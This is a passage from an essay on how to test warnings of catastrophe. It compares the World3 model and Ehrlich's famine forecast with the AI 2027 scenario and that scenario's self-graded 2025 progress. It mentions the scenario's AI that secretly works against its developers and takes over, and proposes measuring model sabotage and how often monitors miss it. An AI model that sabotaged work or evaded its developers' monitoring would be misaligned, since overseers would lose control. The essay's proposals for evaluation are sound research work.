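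Even a confirmed collapse would be weak evidence about AI. World3 concerns food, factories and pollution, while most AI warnings concern machines that escape human control, and a model can be right about the first without being any use for the second. Picking a single case also distorts the record of past warnings. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Critics attacked that warning too, and famine on that scale did not occur. Someone who chose Ehrlich as the precedent could argue, on equally weak grounds, that AI warnings are probably wrong.

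Sinick cautions in the notes that past trends need not predict future ones, which applies to both sides. The world has kept finding more resources, but it may not always do so, and World3's fit to data from the growth phase doesn't guarantee a collapse. Similarly, decades without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about much more capable systems, but rapid progress in AI is not itself evidence that a catastrophe will follow.

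### Grading AI 2027

Many AI warnings contain no predictions that anyone could plot against data. An exception is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed human abilities. In one of its two endings, developers keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people stay in control.

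In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI agents solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, by the middle of 2025. The best models reached about 75 per cent that August. If everything continued at that pace, the events that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 49 months and happen in about May 2029.

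In one respect, this was a better test than World3 has had, because the forecasters had published dated numbers that their forecasts could fall short of, and they reported that this had happened. But they graded their own predictions, which covered less than a year.

The test also has the weakness of the two invented curves. Both endings follow the same path until late 2027, so the results for 2025 can't favour either. Somebody who expected equally fast progress and no danger would have predicted the same benchmark scores. A perfect grade would therefore have supported the forecast of rapid growth in capability, but not the forecast of catastrophe.

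To test the warning itself, forecasters would have to make predictions that a more optimistic rival disagrees with. In *AI 2027*, a model secretly works against its developers before it takes over. Forecasters could therefore predict how often the best models will sabotage work in controlled tests, and what share of planted sabotage their monitors will miss, for each of the next three years. The optimists would publish their own numbers beforehand, and people from neither camp would grade the results. Everyone would also have to agree in advance on what counts as failure, so that nobody could keep moving the date as Warm did with World3's industrial peak.

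The tests would also need to keep working as models improve. METR's current tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably, so a forecast about time horizons may become impossible to check when the answer matters most.

Turner wrote that the collapse in World3 could be fully confirmed only if it happened, or if we knew enough about the thresholds to judge in advance that the model had them right. To confirm a warning about AI without waiting for the disaster, we would need evidence about particular thresholds, such as the level of ability at which a model can evade the monitoring its developers actually use.
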